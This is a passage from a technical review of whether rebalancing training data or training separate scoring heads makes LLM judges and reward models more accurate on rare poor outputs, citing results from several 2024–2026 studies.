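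## Does rebalancing the training data make LLM graders better on poor outputs?

Rebalancing can make an LLM judge much better at catching poor outputs, but the judge usually rejects more good ones as well. The most direct evidence comes from *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared judges trained with and without balanced data and reported results for faulty and correct work separately. Two other teams that rebalanced a judge's data published either overall figures only or no comparison.

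### Removing common examples

The StepWiser judges check solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time. To label the steps without human raters, Xiong and colleagues had a language model finish the solution 16 times from the end of each step. Under their simplest rule, they labeled a step good if at least one of the 16 attempts reached the right answer. Under a second rule, they labeled it good if the success rate after the step stayed above a set fraction (70 or 80 percent) of the rate before it.

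In solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first rule labeled 70.2 percent of the steps good and the second labeled 56.5 percent good. Xiong and colleagues removed good steps until there were as many bad steps as good ones. They then trained the whole judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

To measure the effect of balancing, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge without it. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A judge is counted as correct if it approves every step of a correct solution or finds the first mistake in a faulty one. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge assessed correctly after training on labels from the second rule.

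| Source of problems | Faulty, unbalanced training | Faulty, balanced training | Correct, unbalanced training | Correct, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 80.0 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 72.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 48.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 50.2 |

Balancing raised accuracy on faulty solutions by 20 to 27 points and lowered it on correct solutions in three of the four sets. Judges trained on labels from the first rule showed the same pattern, gaining an average of 27 points on faulty solutions and losing an average of 16 on correct ones.

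Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of solutions that are faulty. If 10 percent of GSM8K solutions were faulty, the unbalanced judge would grade about 90 percent of all solutions correctly, and the balanced judge about 79 percent. The balanced judge is more accurate overall only when more than 39 percent are faulty, but a developer who mainly wants to catch mistakes might prefer it even when far fewer are.

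On GSM8K, the balanced judge may simply be stricter. The bell-curve measure puts faulty and correct solutions about 1.5 standard deviations apart for the unbalanced judge and 1.3 for the balanced one. This measure is only a rough guide, because the judge also has to find the right step. Strictness cannot explain the Omni-MATH result, where accuracy rose by 20 points on faulty solutions and did not fall on correct ones. There, the unbalanced judge seems to have both learned less and acquired a bias.

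This is plausibly because of how reinforcement learning works. The judge writes four verdicts on each step and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a step when all four agree. If it calls a faulty step good 95 percent of the time, all four verdicts will agree 81 percent of the time, and the judge can learn to correct itself only in the other 19 percent. Xiong and colleagues report that the bias towards "correct" grew during training and eventually made training unstable. In earlier experiments, learning had stalled after about 200 updates because the verdicts had become too uniform, so they changed the update rule to keep the verdicts varied.

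The test also magnifies small changes in leniency. Suppose a correct solution has six steps and the judge's errors on them are independent. The judge must approve 96.3 percent of steps to approve 80 percent of such solutions, and 99.2 percent of steps to approve 95.5 percent of them. A rise of three percentage points in the share of steps approved could therefore produce the whole difference on GSM8K.

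Faulty steps were not rare in this experiment, so it is limited evidence about rare poor outputs. Balancing by removal keeps about 60 percent of the data when the mix is 70 to 30, but only 10 percent when it is 95 to 5. The labels are also imperfect. If the model has a 10 percent chance of finishing a hard problem after a sound step, all 16 attempts will fail 19 percent of the time, and the first rule will then label the step faulty.

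Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, used evaluations written by GPT-4 to train Themis, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives scores from 1 to 5. About 56 percent of the evaluations gave a 4, and an early version of Themis trained on all of them gave 4s far too often. After the team removed some of the 4s from the training data, the judge's mean absolute error against human scores fell from 1.068 to 0.908, close to GPT-4's 0.868.

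Rebalancing should normally raise the overall error, as it did in the earlier worked example. It probably lowered the error here because the test answers were worse than the training answers. In the published version of the test set, the average human score is 2.91, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would be more than a point too high on average. Hu and colleagues ran the comparison on an earlier version, but if its scores were similar, rebalancing moved the judge closer to the test distribution. If the test set had contained as high a share of 4s as the training data, rebalancing could have raised the overall error.

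Removing training data seems to have done Themis little harm. For the final version, the team kept 6,404 of 10,000 evaluations of single answers. In a separate experiment, a judge trained on 800 records with a well-chosen mix of tasks scored 0.396 on the team's combined measure, compared with 0.401 for one trained on the full set of about 14,000. A team with only a few hundred human ratings has much less data it can discard.

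### What overall figures can hide

Hu and colleagues don't report error at each score, but their overall figures give some indication of where Themis improved. Besides mean error, they measured agreement, which is 1 for an exact match with the human score, 0.25 for a miss of one point and 0 for anything worse. If balancing had only turned one-point misses into exact matches, the 0.16 drop in mean error would have raised agreement by 0.12. It rose by only 0.012, from 0.455 to 0.467. Most of the improvement must therefore have involved errors of two points or more. For a judge that overuses 4, such errors occur mainly on answers that people scored 1 or 2. This is indirect evidence that balancing helped with poor answers.

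The finished judge still agreed less with people on tasks where answers were weak. Across eight kinds of task, its agreement with people correlated at 0.82 with the task's average human score. Agreement was 0.79 on open-ended questions, where answers averaged 3.66, and 0.52 on mathematical questions, where they averaged 2.44. The correlation was weaker, at 0.43, on a second test set with ten kinds of task. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that struggles with a task also struggles to judge it. The same pattern would appear if the judge scored poor answers too high, and task averages can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

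An overall score can also make two very different weaknesses look equally serious. Xiong and colleagues trained a version of their 7-billion-parameter judge on balanced data but had it give verdicts without first writing out any reasoning. It scored 47.9 on ProcessBench, the same as the judge trained without balancing, while the full version scored 60.5. (The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions, averaged over the four sets.) The judge without written reasoning got 40 percent of faulty solutions and 62 percent of correct ones right. The judge without balancing got 36 and 73 percent right, so it was far more likely to approve solutions.

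The RecGPT Team's *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. The system uses language models to describe a shopper's interests and suggest tags for items that might suit them, and an LLM judge to decide whether those outputs are acceptable. The team fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, but some verdicts were far more common than others, which biased the judge towards the common ones. The team therefore rebalanced the data.

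The team reports accuracy A, recall a (the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts) and precision v (the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable). Together they determine g, the share of outputs that are acceptable, and d, the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge rejects:

g = (1 − A) / (1 − 2a + a/v)

d = 1 − g·a(1/v − 1) / (1 − g)

The results, in percent, are:

| Task | Unacceptable outputs rejected, before fine-tuning | Unacceptable outputs rejected, after | Acceptable outputs accepted, before | Acceptable outputs accepted, after |
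|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' interests | 12 | 61 | 98 | 86 |
| Item tags | 62 | 84 | 92 | 95 |

Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted nearly nine in ten unacceptable descriptions of shoppers' interests. For each task, the figures from before and after fine-tuning give almost the same value of g, about 65 percent for interests and 85 percent for tags, which supports the calculation.

Rebalancing may account for only part of the improvement, because the team compared a fine-tuned judge with one that had no task-specific training. The team states that rebalancing improved accuracy on under-represented classes but gives no figures for a judge fine-tuned on unbalanced data. The other studies of fine-tuned judges covered earlier suggest that training on human verdicts can bring a large improvement on its own.

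### Adding real and invented failures

The RecGPT Team rebalanced its training data by keeping human-labelled examples of the rare classes from all previous rounds of annotation and removing some examples of the common classes, giving priority to recent ones when choosing which to keep. Reusing old labels adds distinct examples of failure, which should carry less risk of memorisation than repeating a few examples.

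Rebalancing may also teach the judge to recognise an older model's style instead of its mistakes. This could happen if the poor examples come from many past rounds and the good ones mostly from the latest, because the poor ones will then tend to come from older versions of the model. Testing the judge on poor outputs from the latest model alone would expose this.

Where real failures are too scarce to collect, developers can invent them. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, did this for a translation grader at Google. The grader has 13 billion parameters and works much like a reward model, predicting a number from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a terrible one. The researchers damaged existing translations in set ways and gave each kind of damage a score. They then tested how often the grader ranked an undamaged translation above a damaged one:

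| Invented failure | How the researchers made it | Training score | Correct rankings without invented examples | Correct rankings with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | No text at all | 25 | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Gibberish | Random words from the target language | 25 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated | A human translation of some other text | 25 | 81.0% | 99.1% |
| Missing text | One sentence removed, or 20 to 80 percent of the words cut from the end | 5 to 25 | 68.8% | 96.3% |
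| Missing final punctuation | Last mark removed from a human translation | 1 | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Without synthetic examples in its training data, the grader failed to rank a real translation above an empty string almost half the time. Adding a small proportion of them fixed this. The researchers trained the whole model in two rounds, with one synthetic example of each kind for every 100 real ones in the first round and one for every 5,000 in the second.

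The improvement hardly carried over to translations that people had rated. The grader's accuracy at ranking two translations of the same text rose from 61.2 to 61.8 percent for English to German and from 57.4 to 57.7 percent for English to Chinese, but fell from 54.6 to 54.4 percent for Chinese to English. Juraska and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

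One explanation is that such failures are rare in the rated translations, as the researchers point out, so the grader would have few chances to use what it had learned. The other is that learning to spot invented failures doesn't help much with real ones. An average over all translations can't show which explanation is right, because the few worst translations barely affect it.

The invented failures may not resemble real ones. The researchers made the test examples with the same methods as the training examples, so a high result partly reflects familiarity with those methods. Cutting off the end of a text often leaves a sentence that stops halfway, whereas a real translation can omit a clause and still read smoothly. Chat answers would have the same problem. Pairing a prompt with an answer to a different prompt is an easy way to make a bad example, but a real answer that misses the point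 usually stays on topic.

The scores given to invented failures can also be wrong. To create examples of missing punctuation, Juraska and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from human translations and assumed the rest was perfect. Some of the translations had other faults, so a score of 1 was too favourable. The researchers suspect this is one reason training on these examples brought so little improvement.

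Training a grader on one kind of failure doesn't guarantee that it will detect another. The previous version, MetricX-23, was trained on empty translations but on none of the other failures in the table. It ranked every empty translation correctly, but ranked a single copy of a translation above two copies in a row only 38 percent of the time. MetricX-24 did show some transfer. Adding synthetic examples of other failures to its training data raised its accuracy on repeated translations from 87.6 to 94.4 percent, even though none of those examples included any repetition.

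Juraska and colleagues also tried adding human ratings from more than 40 other language pairs, instead of invented failures, to the second round of training. Accuracy rose to 99.6 percent on repetition and from 81.0 to 92.1 percent on fluent but unrelated translations. The extra ratings made almost no difference on empty translations, so the invented examples were still necessary for those.

### Letting training set the weights

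All of these methods require someone to decide how much each kind of example should count. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the training process decide this for a judge that picks the better of two computer programs. Most of their training data came from older, easier programming problems, with solutions by relatively weak models. They also had a small set closer to what the judge would be used on.

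Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the judge on the weighted training data. The second changes the weights so that the first update does more to improve the judge on the small set. With ordinary gradient descent, the change in the weight of example i is proportional to

gᵢ · g_small

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example and g_small is the gradient of the loss on the small set. The product is positive when learning from the example also helps on the small set, so the example's weight goes up. It is close to zero for an example that the judge has already mastered, because gᵢ is then tiny. Halfway through training, weights were rising for about 60 percent of medium and hard problems and 45 percent of easy ones.

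Learned weights raised accuracy on hard problems from 69.0 to 71.6 percent, averaged over ten test runs. Adding the small set to the ordinary training data gave only 67.7 percent, so the set helped by guiding the weights. The gain is still uncertain. The percentages fit a set of 61 hard problems, so the gain would be about one and a half problems. The ten runs also varied only the random sampling at test time, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the judge again.

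Qin and colleagues also tried fixed inverse-frequency weights for six groups of problems, defined by difficulty and source website. The judge's accuracy on hard problems, averaged over programs from four models, was 36.9 percent with fixed weights and 38.9 percent with learned weights. They argue that fixed weights cannot adapt as the judge learns.

None of this measures accuracy on poor outputs, because the groups reflect problem difficulty and the judge gives no scores. A developer could adapt the method by learning one weight for each score, but would have to choose the small set carefully. If 0.5 percent of live outputs are poor, a representative sample of 200 would contain only one on average, and the weights would adjust almost entirely to the good outputs. The small set would need a much higher share of poor outputs than live outputs have, so someone would still have to decide how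 much poor outputs should count.

Du and colleagues left the training data unbalanced and changed the reward. Their method compares the scores for a whole batch with the true scores, using the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 Cov(s, y) / [Var(s) + Var(y) + (s̄ − ȳ)²]

Here s is the predicted scores, y is the true scores, and s̄ and ȳ are their means. The coefficient is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the model gives every item the same score. To calculate the reward for one prediction, the method combines it with the model's average predictions for the other items in the batch.

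Suppose a batch has seven outputs that deserve a 4 and one that deserves a 1. A judge that gives all eight a 4 gets a reward of 0. Lowering the poor output's score to 3 raises the reward to 0.57, and lowering it to 2 raises it to 0.91. A reward based on the average error would rise by the same amount with each of those one-point reductions.

The batch reward should reduce shrinkage without removing it. For a fixed ranking of outputs, the coefficient is highest when the predicted scores have the same mean and spread as the true ones. The HelpSteer2 reward model from earlier explains half of the variation in helpfulness, so matching the spread of the human ratings requires stretching its scores around their mean by a factor of about 1.41. This cuts its average error on answers rated 0 from 1.44 points to 0.84.

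Very skewed scores make this reward less useful. If every output in a batch deserves a 4, the covariance is zero whatever the judge predicts, so the judge learns nothing useful from that batch. In the two-score example, with 5 percent poor outputs and batches of eight, this would happen in about two thirds of the batches. The developer would need larger batches or would have to ensure that each one contained some poor outputs, which is also a form of resampling.

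Du and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Besides the age and film-rating tasks mentioned earlier, the models estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands. Du and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, with especially large gains for values with few or a moderate number of training examples. Film ratings are the closest of these to quality scores, but the models predicted them from posters, which are weak evidence of how good a film is.

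## Does training the scoring head separately make LLM graders better on poor outputs?

There seems to be no published test of both remedies together on an LLM grader. A direct test would take a judge or reward model trained on ordinary data, freeze its backbone, refit the scoring head on rebalanced scores, and compare the error on poor outputs before and after. The closest studies fit new heads to frozen LLMs, but mostly on ratings in their natural proportions or on pairs of answers.

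Studies of separately trained scoring heads have mixed results. A frozen LLM often holds more information about quality than its written score conveys. But in the one study that gives results for each human score, the separately trained heads scored the worst answers even higher than the original judge did. The other studies' main results are averages over all outputs or pairs, which can't show whether scores for poor outputs became more accurate.

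### New heads on a frozen judge

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, split grading into two steps. A frozen judge first writes a rationale and a score b. Its final layer turns the rationale into a vector h of 4,096 numbers, and a small regression model then predicts the human score. The least-squares version is

s = w·h + ab + c

This is an ordinary linear scoring head with the judge's own score as an extra feature. The other version treats each score k as a separate category:

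p(k) ∝ exp(w_k·h + a_k log p_k + c_k)

Here p_k is the probability that the judge originally gave to score k. The constant c_k, which Sahoo and colleagues call a "population bias", reflects how common score k is in the training ratings. They left in the resulting preference for common scores, which rebalancing is meant to remove.

One of their judges was Prometheus, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned for grading. The heads learned from about 2,030 HelpSteer2 answers. The published counts of human and predicted scores on 1,038 other answers give these average errors:

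| Human score | Answers | Prometheus's written score | Least-squares head | Category head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 78 | +2.08 | +2.44 | +3.05 |
| 1 | 93 | +1.46 | +1.69 | +2.59 |
| 2 | 123 | +0.73 | +0.78 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 312 | −0.07 | −0.13 | +0.73 |
| 4 (highest) | 432 | −1.10 | −1.13 | −0.22 |

The least-squares head reduced the overall error but increased the error on the worst answers. Averaged over ten training sets, it cut the mean squared error from 2.23 to 1.43 and raised the correlation with human scores from 0.197 to 0.295. Prometheus gave 27 of the 78 worst answers a 0, while the least-squares head gave none of them a 0 and only three a 1.

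The shrinkage formula from earlier predicts this. A correlation of 0.295 means that the head explains about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. With a mean rating of 2.89, the formula gives an expected error of 0.91 × 2.89, or 2.64 points, on answers rated 0. Training also penalised large weights, which pulls predictions further towards the mean. The researchers set the strength of that penalty by cross-validation on ratings that were mostly high.

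The category head did worse. It gave the top score to 852 of the 1,038 answers, including 56 of the 78 worst. Its accuracy averaged 41.6 percent over the ten training sets, the same as giving every answer in the test set a 4.

Both heads told bad answers from good ones about as well as Prometheus did. By the bell-curve measure used earlier, the worst answers are 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations below the answers that people rated 3 or 4, whether Prometheus or either head does the scoring. The heads mainly raised the scores. Flagging every answer that the least-squares head scored 2 or lower would catch 41 of the 78 worst answers, along with 102 of the 744 good ones. Flagging the answers Prometheus scored 0 would catch 27 of the worst and 46 of the good ones.

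The same thing happened on a set of 6,312 summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. Prometheus gave the lowest score to 167 of the 231 worst summaries, but also to 1,535 better ones. The least-squares head gave all 231 a score of 3 or more. It reduced mean squared error over all summaries from 6.35 to 2.63, but raised the average error on the worst ones from 1.0 to 3.2 points. The heads were trained on 859 summaries. If the proportions matched the test set, only about 30 of those had the lowest rating, which is very few for fitting 4,096 weights.

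### Would rebalancing have fixed these heads?

The earlier formula for rebalancing a linear head can be used to estimate the effect of refitting the least-squares head with equal weight on all five HelpSteer2 ratings. If the formula's conditions hold, the average score would fall from 2.64 to about 1.78 for the worst answers and from 2.99 to about 2.22 for the best answers.

Nearly all of that change is a downward shift in scores. The average scores of the best and worst answers would still differ by less than half a point on a scale that spans four points. Rebalancing would spread the head's errors more evenly between good and poor answers, but the features are too weak for any linear head to separate the answers well.

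The category head would be easier to correct. If the training ratings had the same proportions as the test set, subtracting the logarithm of each score's share of the training ratings would raise the log odds of a 0 over a 4 by log(432/78), or 1.71. This would lower some of the 56 mistaken 4s, but how many depends on the probabilities the head predicted for them.

Part of the weakness probably comes from the source of the features. Sahoo and colleagues compressed Prometheus's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 384 and compared them with those of MiniLM, a small general-purpose text encoder whose vectors are already that length. Neither set of vectors consistently gave more accurate ratings. The heads therefore seem to have relied on the wording of the rationale, which any decent encoder can represent. If the judge overlooks a factual error and writes an approving rationale, a head fitted to that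 rationale has no information about the error.

Fine-tuning the whole judge on the same data did not reliably solve the problem either. On HelpSteer2, it gave Prometheus a higher correlation than the least-squares head did (0.336 compared with 0.295), but it gave a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B a lower one (0.225 compared with 0.290). Training the heads took about 1.3 minutes of GPU time, compared with 27 for fine-tuning.

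### Do the features hold more than the written score?

A new head can instead use the judge's internal features from just before the judge writes a score. These features may contain distinctions that the written score loses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 gave both answers the same score on a 1-to-10 scale in about 40 percent of the preference pairs.

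The researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple scoring heads on a frozen model, to the features of three judges. The probes learned from pairs in which one answer was labelled good and the other bad. The table compares them with the judges' written scores on ten sets of pairs and on up to seven sets of individually rated answers:

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly, written score | Pairs ranked correctly, probe | Correlation with ratings, written score | Correlation with ratings, probe |
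|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 66% | 73% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.46 |

(The correlations for Prometheus leave out one set that has no result for its written scores.)

The probes ranked pairs better but did the same or worse at matching ratings. Their training explains much of this. They were trained on labels of "good" or "bad", which don't distinguish a 2 from a 3, and the researchers note that the loss pushes the probes' outputs towards the two extremes. Such a probe could help choose between two answers but still give a poor answer the wrong rating.

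Some of the gain on pairs was available without a new head. Averaging Phi-4's digit scores, weighted by their probabilities, ranked 80 percent of pairs correctly, the same as the probe, and kept the correlation with ratings at 0.59. For Qwen3-14B, the weighted average ranked 64 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 78 percent for the probe. A separate head is most useful when the judge's digit probabilities are unreliable.

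One of the rating sets, from UltraFeedback, contained only the rejected answer from each pair. On these answers, the probes did about as well as the written scores. The correlations were 0.74 for both with Phi-4, and 0.74 for the probes and 0.72 for the written scores with Qwen3-14B. But the rejected answers had a mean rating of 3.32 out of 5, so most were mediocre rather than poor.

The researchers trained a second set of probes without preference labels, treating answers from stronger models as good and answers from weaker models as bad. On pairs, these probes did about as well as those trained on preference pairs, but Phi-4's did worse at ranking answers from 22 models. Its rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the Phi-4 probe trained on preference pairs and 0.38 for Phi-4's written scores. The probes trained without preference labels may have partly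 learned to recognise the style of a weak model.

### Using the middle layers

The last layer of a language model has to predict the next word, and it may lose some of the information about an answer's quality that earlier layers contain. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scores taken from each layer agreed with human ratings. In two models with 32 layers, agreement was highest between about layers 20 and 30 and dropped in the last layers.

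Their method, LAGER, combines all the layers. For each possible score k, it takes the usual weight vector u_k for that digit, applies it to the features h_l of every layer l, and adds up the results with one weight per layer:

z_k = Σ_l v_l (u_k·h_l) = u_k·(Σ_l v_l h_l)

LAGER then converts the values z_k into probabilities and averages the scores. As the right-hand side shows, it leaves the digit vectors unchanged and applies them to a different mixture of features. A model with 32 layers needs 33 layer weights, including one for the input embeddings, so a small set of human ratings is enough to fit them.

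The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on the original HelpSteer dataset when the judge gives a score directly and when it writes out its reasoning first:

| Judge | Direct, written digit | Direct, weighted average | Direct, LAGER | Reasoning first, written digit | Reasoning first, LAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.374 | 0.464 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.420 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.472 |
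| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.504 | 0.494 | 0.519 |

Using the middle layers helped Llama-3.1-8B a good deal when it scored answers directly, but hardly at all when it reasoned in writing first. The written reasoning seems to bring out much of the same information. At least for this model, learning the layer weights mattered less than having access to the layers. Its average correlation over three benchmarks was 0.482 with equal weights and 0.484 with learned weights. InternLM3-8B improved from 0.436 to 0.501 with learned weights, so equal weights aren't always enough.

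Lai and colleagues also report that LAGER reduces the bias towards high scores. On Flask, another set of human-rated answers, LAGER's scores were distributed lower than the written digits and closer to the human scores. But they had first rescaled each set of scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If a judge's scores run from 3 to 5, for example, its 3s become 0s. The comparison therefore shows that LAGER spreads its scores out more evenly, but not whether it gives poor answers low scores on the original scale.

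Lai and colleagues fitted the layer weights to human ratings with a loss that combined cross-entropy and squared error, and they describe no rebalancing. Both losses lead to shrinkage when scores are skewed. Refitting the 33 weights on rebalanced ratings would be one of the easiest ways to try both remedies together, since even a few dozen poor answers could help fit such a small model. However, the refit could only find a better mixture of layers, because the digit vectors would stay fixed.

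### Evidence for a separate scoring stage

The case for training a new scoring head would be stronger if LLM judges evaluated an answer in one part of the network and converted that evaluation into a score in another. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for this division in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They started from the observation that a model's judgment can change with the answer format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the same descriptions were similar.

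The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in content that should change the rating. They ran the model on both prompts, then replaced internal signals from one run with signals from the other to find the connections that changed the rating. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections accounted for nearly all of the difference. They traced a second set of connections for yes-or-no versions of the same tasks and called the overlap between the two sets the "latent evaluator".

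Of the 17 attention heads classified in Gemma-3-12B, three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only yes-or-no answers. Attention heads are units inside the backbone and are unrelated to the scoring head. The shared heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, in line with the layers that LAGER found most useful.

To test whether the shared part carries the judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied its activity from a prompt with a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. The table shows how often the answer became positive:

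| Model | Sentence similarity | Logical inference | Answer preference | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 4% | 41% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

The division between the shared part and the output stage is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B and much less so for the other models. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the output stage in those models rejects the copied pattern, citing experiments in which altering a single direction in the shared part did change the output. They also acknowledge that the shared pattern may depend on the format in the cases that failed. In Gemma-3-12B, the shared part is evidently also used for tasks other than evaluation, since switching it off reduced accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 79 to 18 percent, while switching off an equal number of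 random components reduced it only to 56 percent.

The direction that carries the judgement can be used as a score without human labels. On small sets of preference data, this score did better than the written rating in four of the five models. On Yelp reviews, which use the same one-to-five scale as the prompt, the probability-weighted average still did better than this score.

These findings support training a separate head in general, because a head attached to the shared part of the model bypasses an unreliable output stage. They don't establish that the output stage causes high scores for poor outputs. Changing verdicts between formats is a different fault from favouring common scores. The transfer test also moved only favourable judgements, so it doesn't show whether unfavourable ones would reach the output as easily.

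### A new head or better features?

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between refitting a head and improving the features. It studies a "decision model", a judge trained to attach probabilities to its verdicts. To check whether that judge did well only because of a better-tuned head, the researchers also fitted a new head to the frozen features of the base model, Qwen3.8-27B. They measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

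| Features and head | PPE | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, new head | 0.198 | 0.366 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Decision model, original head rescaled | 0.179 | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.212 |
| Decision model, new head | 0.177 | 0.322 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters), rescaled | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

On PPE, a benchmark for reward models, the new head improved the base model's score from 0.217 to 0.198 (lower is better). Training the features as well brought it to 0.177, so the two steps contributed about equally. Once the features were good, a new head was hardly better than the original head with an adjustable scale and shift. This fits the earlier argument that a calibration curve often works as well as a refitted head.

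RewardBench 2 is an exception, since the base model did as well as the decision model when both had new heads. On RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the smaller Skywork model scored far higher than either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* concludes that closing this gap requires fine-tuning on preference data, not just refitting the head. None of these figures measures poor outputs separately.

A linear head also uses the same weights for every question. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the researchers modelled a judge's verdict as a weighted sum of its assessments of an answer's attributes, then changed the weights to match a different set of preferences. Fine-tuning on all the data worked better than this reweighting for three of four judges. The researchers suggest that judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next, which a single set of weights cannot reproduce. For example, a missing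 warning hardly matters in a poem but could make medical advice dangerous. A head that must score both kinds of failure needs features that already depend on the question.

The evidence from graders that handle images is less favourable to full fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares linear heads on frozen models with models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V, a preference dataset. The fine-tuned models did better on VL-RewardBench, but only because 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs were also in RLAIF-V. They got 80 percent of those pairs right, compared with 60 to 64 percent for models that had never seen the data, and had no lead on the other 921 pairs. The overlap alone would have added four or five points to their overall score.

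However, a linear head on frozen features was less accurate than the same model used as a generative judge. On four tasks involving text and images, the head on a 32-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the generative judge.

Linear heads can also succeed or fail because they rely on a shortcut, such as answer length. On pairs about safety and bias, heads on a 2-billion-parameter model were right 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for heads on an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's head tended to score short answers higher (a correlation of −0.57 with length), while the larger model's head tended to score long ones higher (+0.44). If the safe answer is often a brief refusal, a preference for short answers would produce high accuracy without detecting any harm. A head refitted on a few dozen poor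 outputs could also rely on their length, and rebalancing would strengthen that reliance.

The features for rare failures may also be weaker than the rest. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes that reward models process rare inputs with specialised groups of neurons that get too little training to be reliable. If that is right, refitting the head would not fix the main fault. Liu's remedy is to find those neurons, create training examples that activate them and gradually increase the weight of rare inputs. The paper has no experiments, but Kang and colleagues tried a similar schedule of gradual weighting on photographs, and it helped rare classes less than refitting the classifier did.

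### Updating the head during reinforcement learning

When a reward model guides the training of another model, the outputs it scores keep changing. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take a lot of compute, so in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze its backbone and updated only the parts after it. Their method, R2M, updates the scoring head together with a small module that brings in features from the model under training. For comparison, they also tried updating only the scoring head.

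The table shows how often an evaluator preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. The model in every row was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and the dialogue results are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring head updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
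| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the head improved dialogue results slightly but lowered summary results by 8 points. Retraining the whole reward model beforehand caused a similar loss on summaries, so the loss isn't specific to updating the head. R2M did better on all three measures. Replacing its additional features with random noise removed the benefit in a dialogue test, so the improvement depended on giving the head new information.

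These heads learn from new answers labeled by the reward model's own scores instead of by people, which is particularly risky for poor outputs. For each prompt, the model is trained on a pair, with its highest-scored answer as the winner and its lowest-scored answer as the loser. If it wrongly scores a poor answer highest, the update raises that answer's score further relative to the loser's. Another part of the loss widens the gaps between scores for the same prompt, which can make the error even larger.

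On a separate test with UltraFeedback pairs, R2M raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3 percent to 77.4 or 78.6 percent, depending on the model being trained. This suggests the self-made labels were right often enough to help overall. But accuracy on pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on poor outputs.

### Two stages without a frozen backbone

Some methods train judges in two stages but do not separate the features from the score. For example, TRACT, the method behind the switch from cross-entropy to squared error described earlier, changes the backbone in both stages. Chiang and colleagues first fine-tune a judge on reasoning written by a stronger model. That judge then writes its own reasoning for the training examples, and they fine-tune the original model on the result, so that it learns from reasoning closer to what it will produce in use.

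*REAL*, by Zhang and colleagues, extends this approach with reinforcement learning. One part of its training objective rewards reasoning that leads to an accurate score, and the other directly corrects the final prediction. Both parts train the same network at the same time, so the scoring layer is never trained on fixed features. If either method scored poor outputs more accurately, the gain could come from better reasoning, better features or the different loss, so it would not be evidence for training the scoring head separately.

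## How should a remedy be tested on rare poor outputs?

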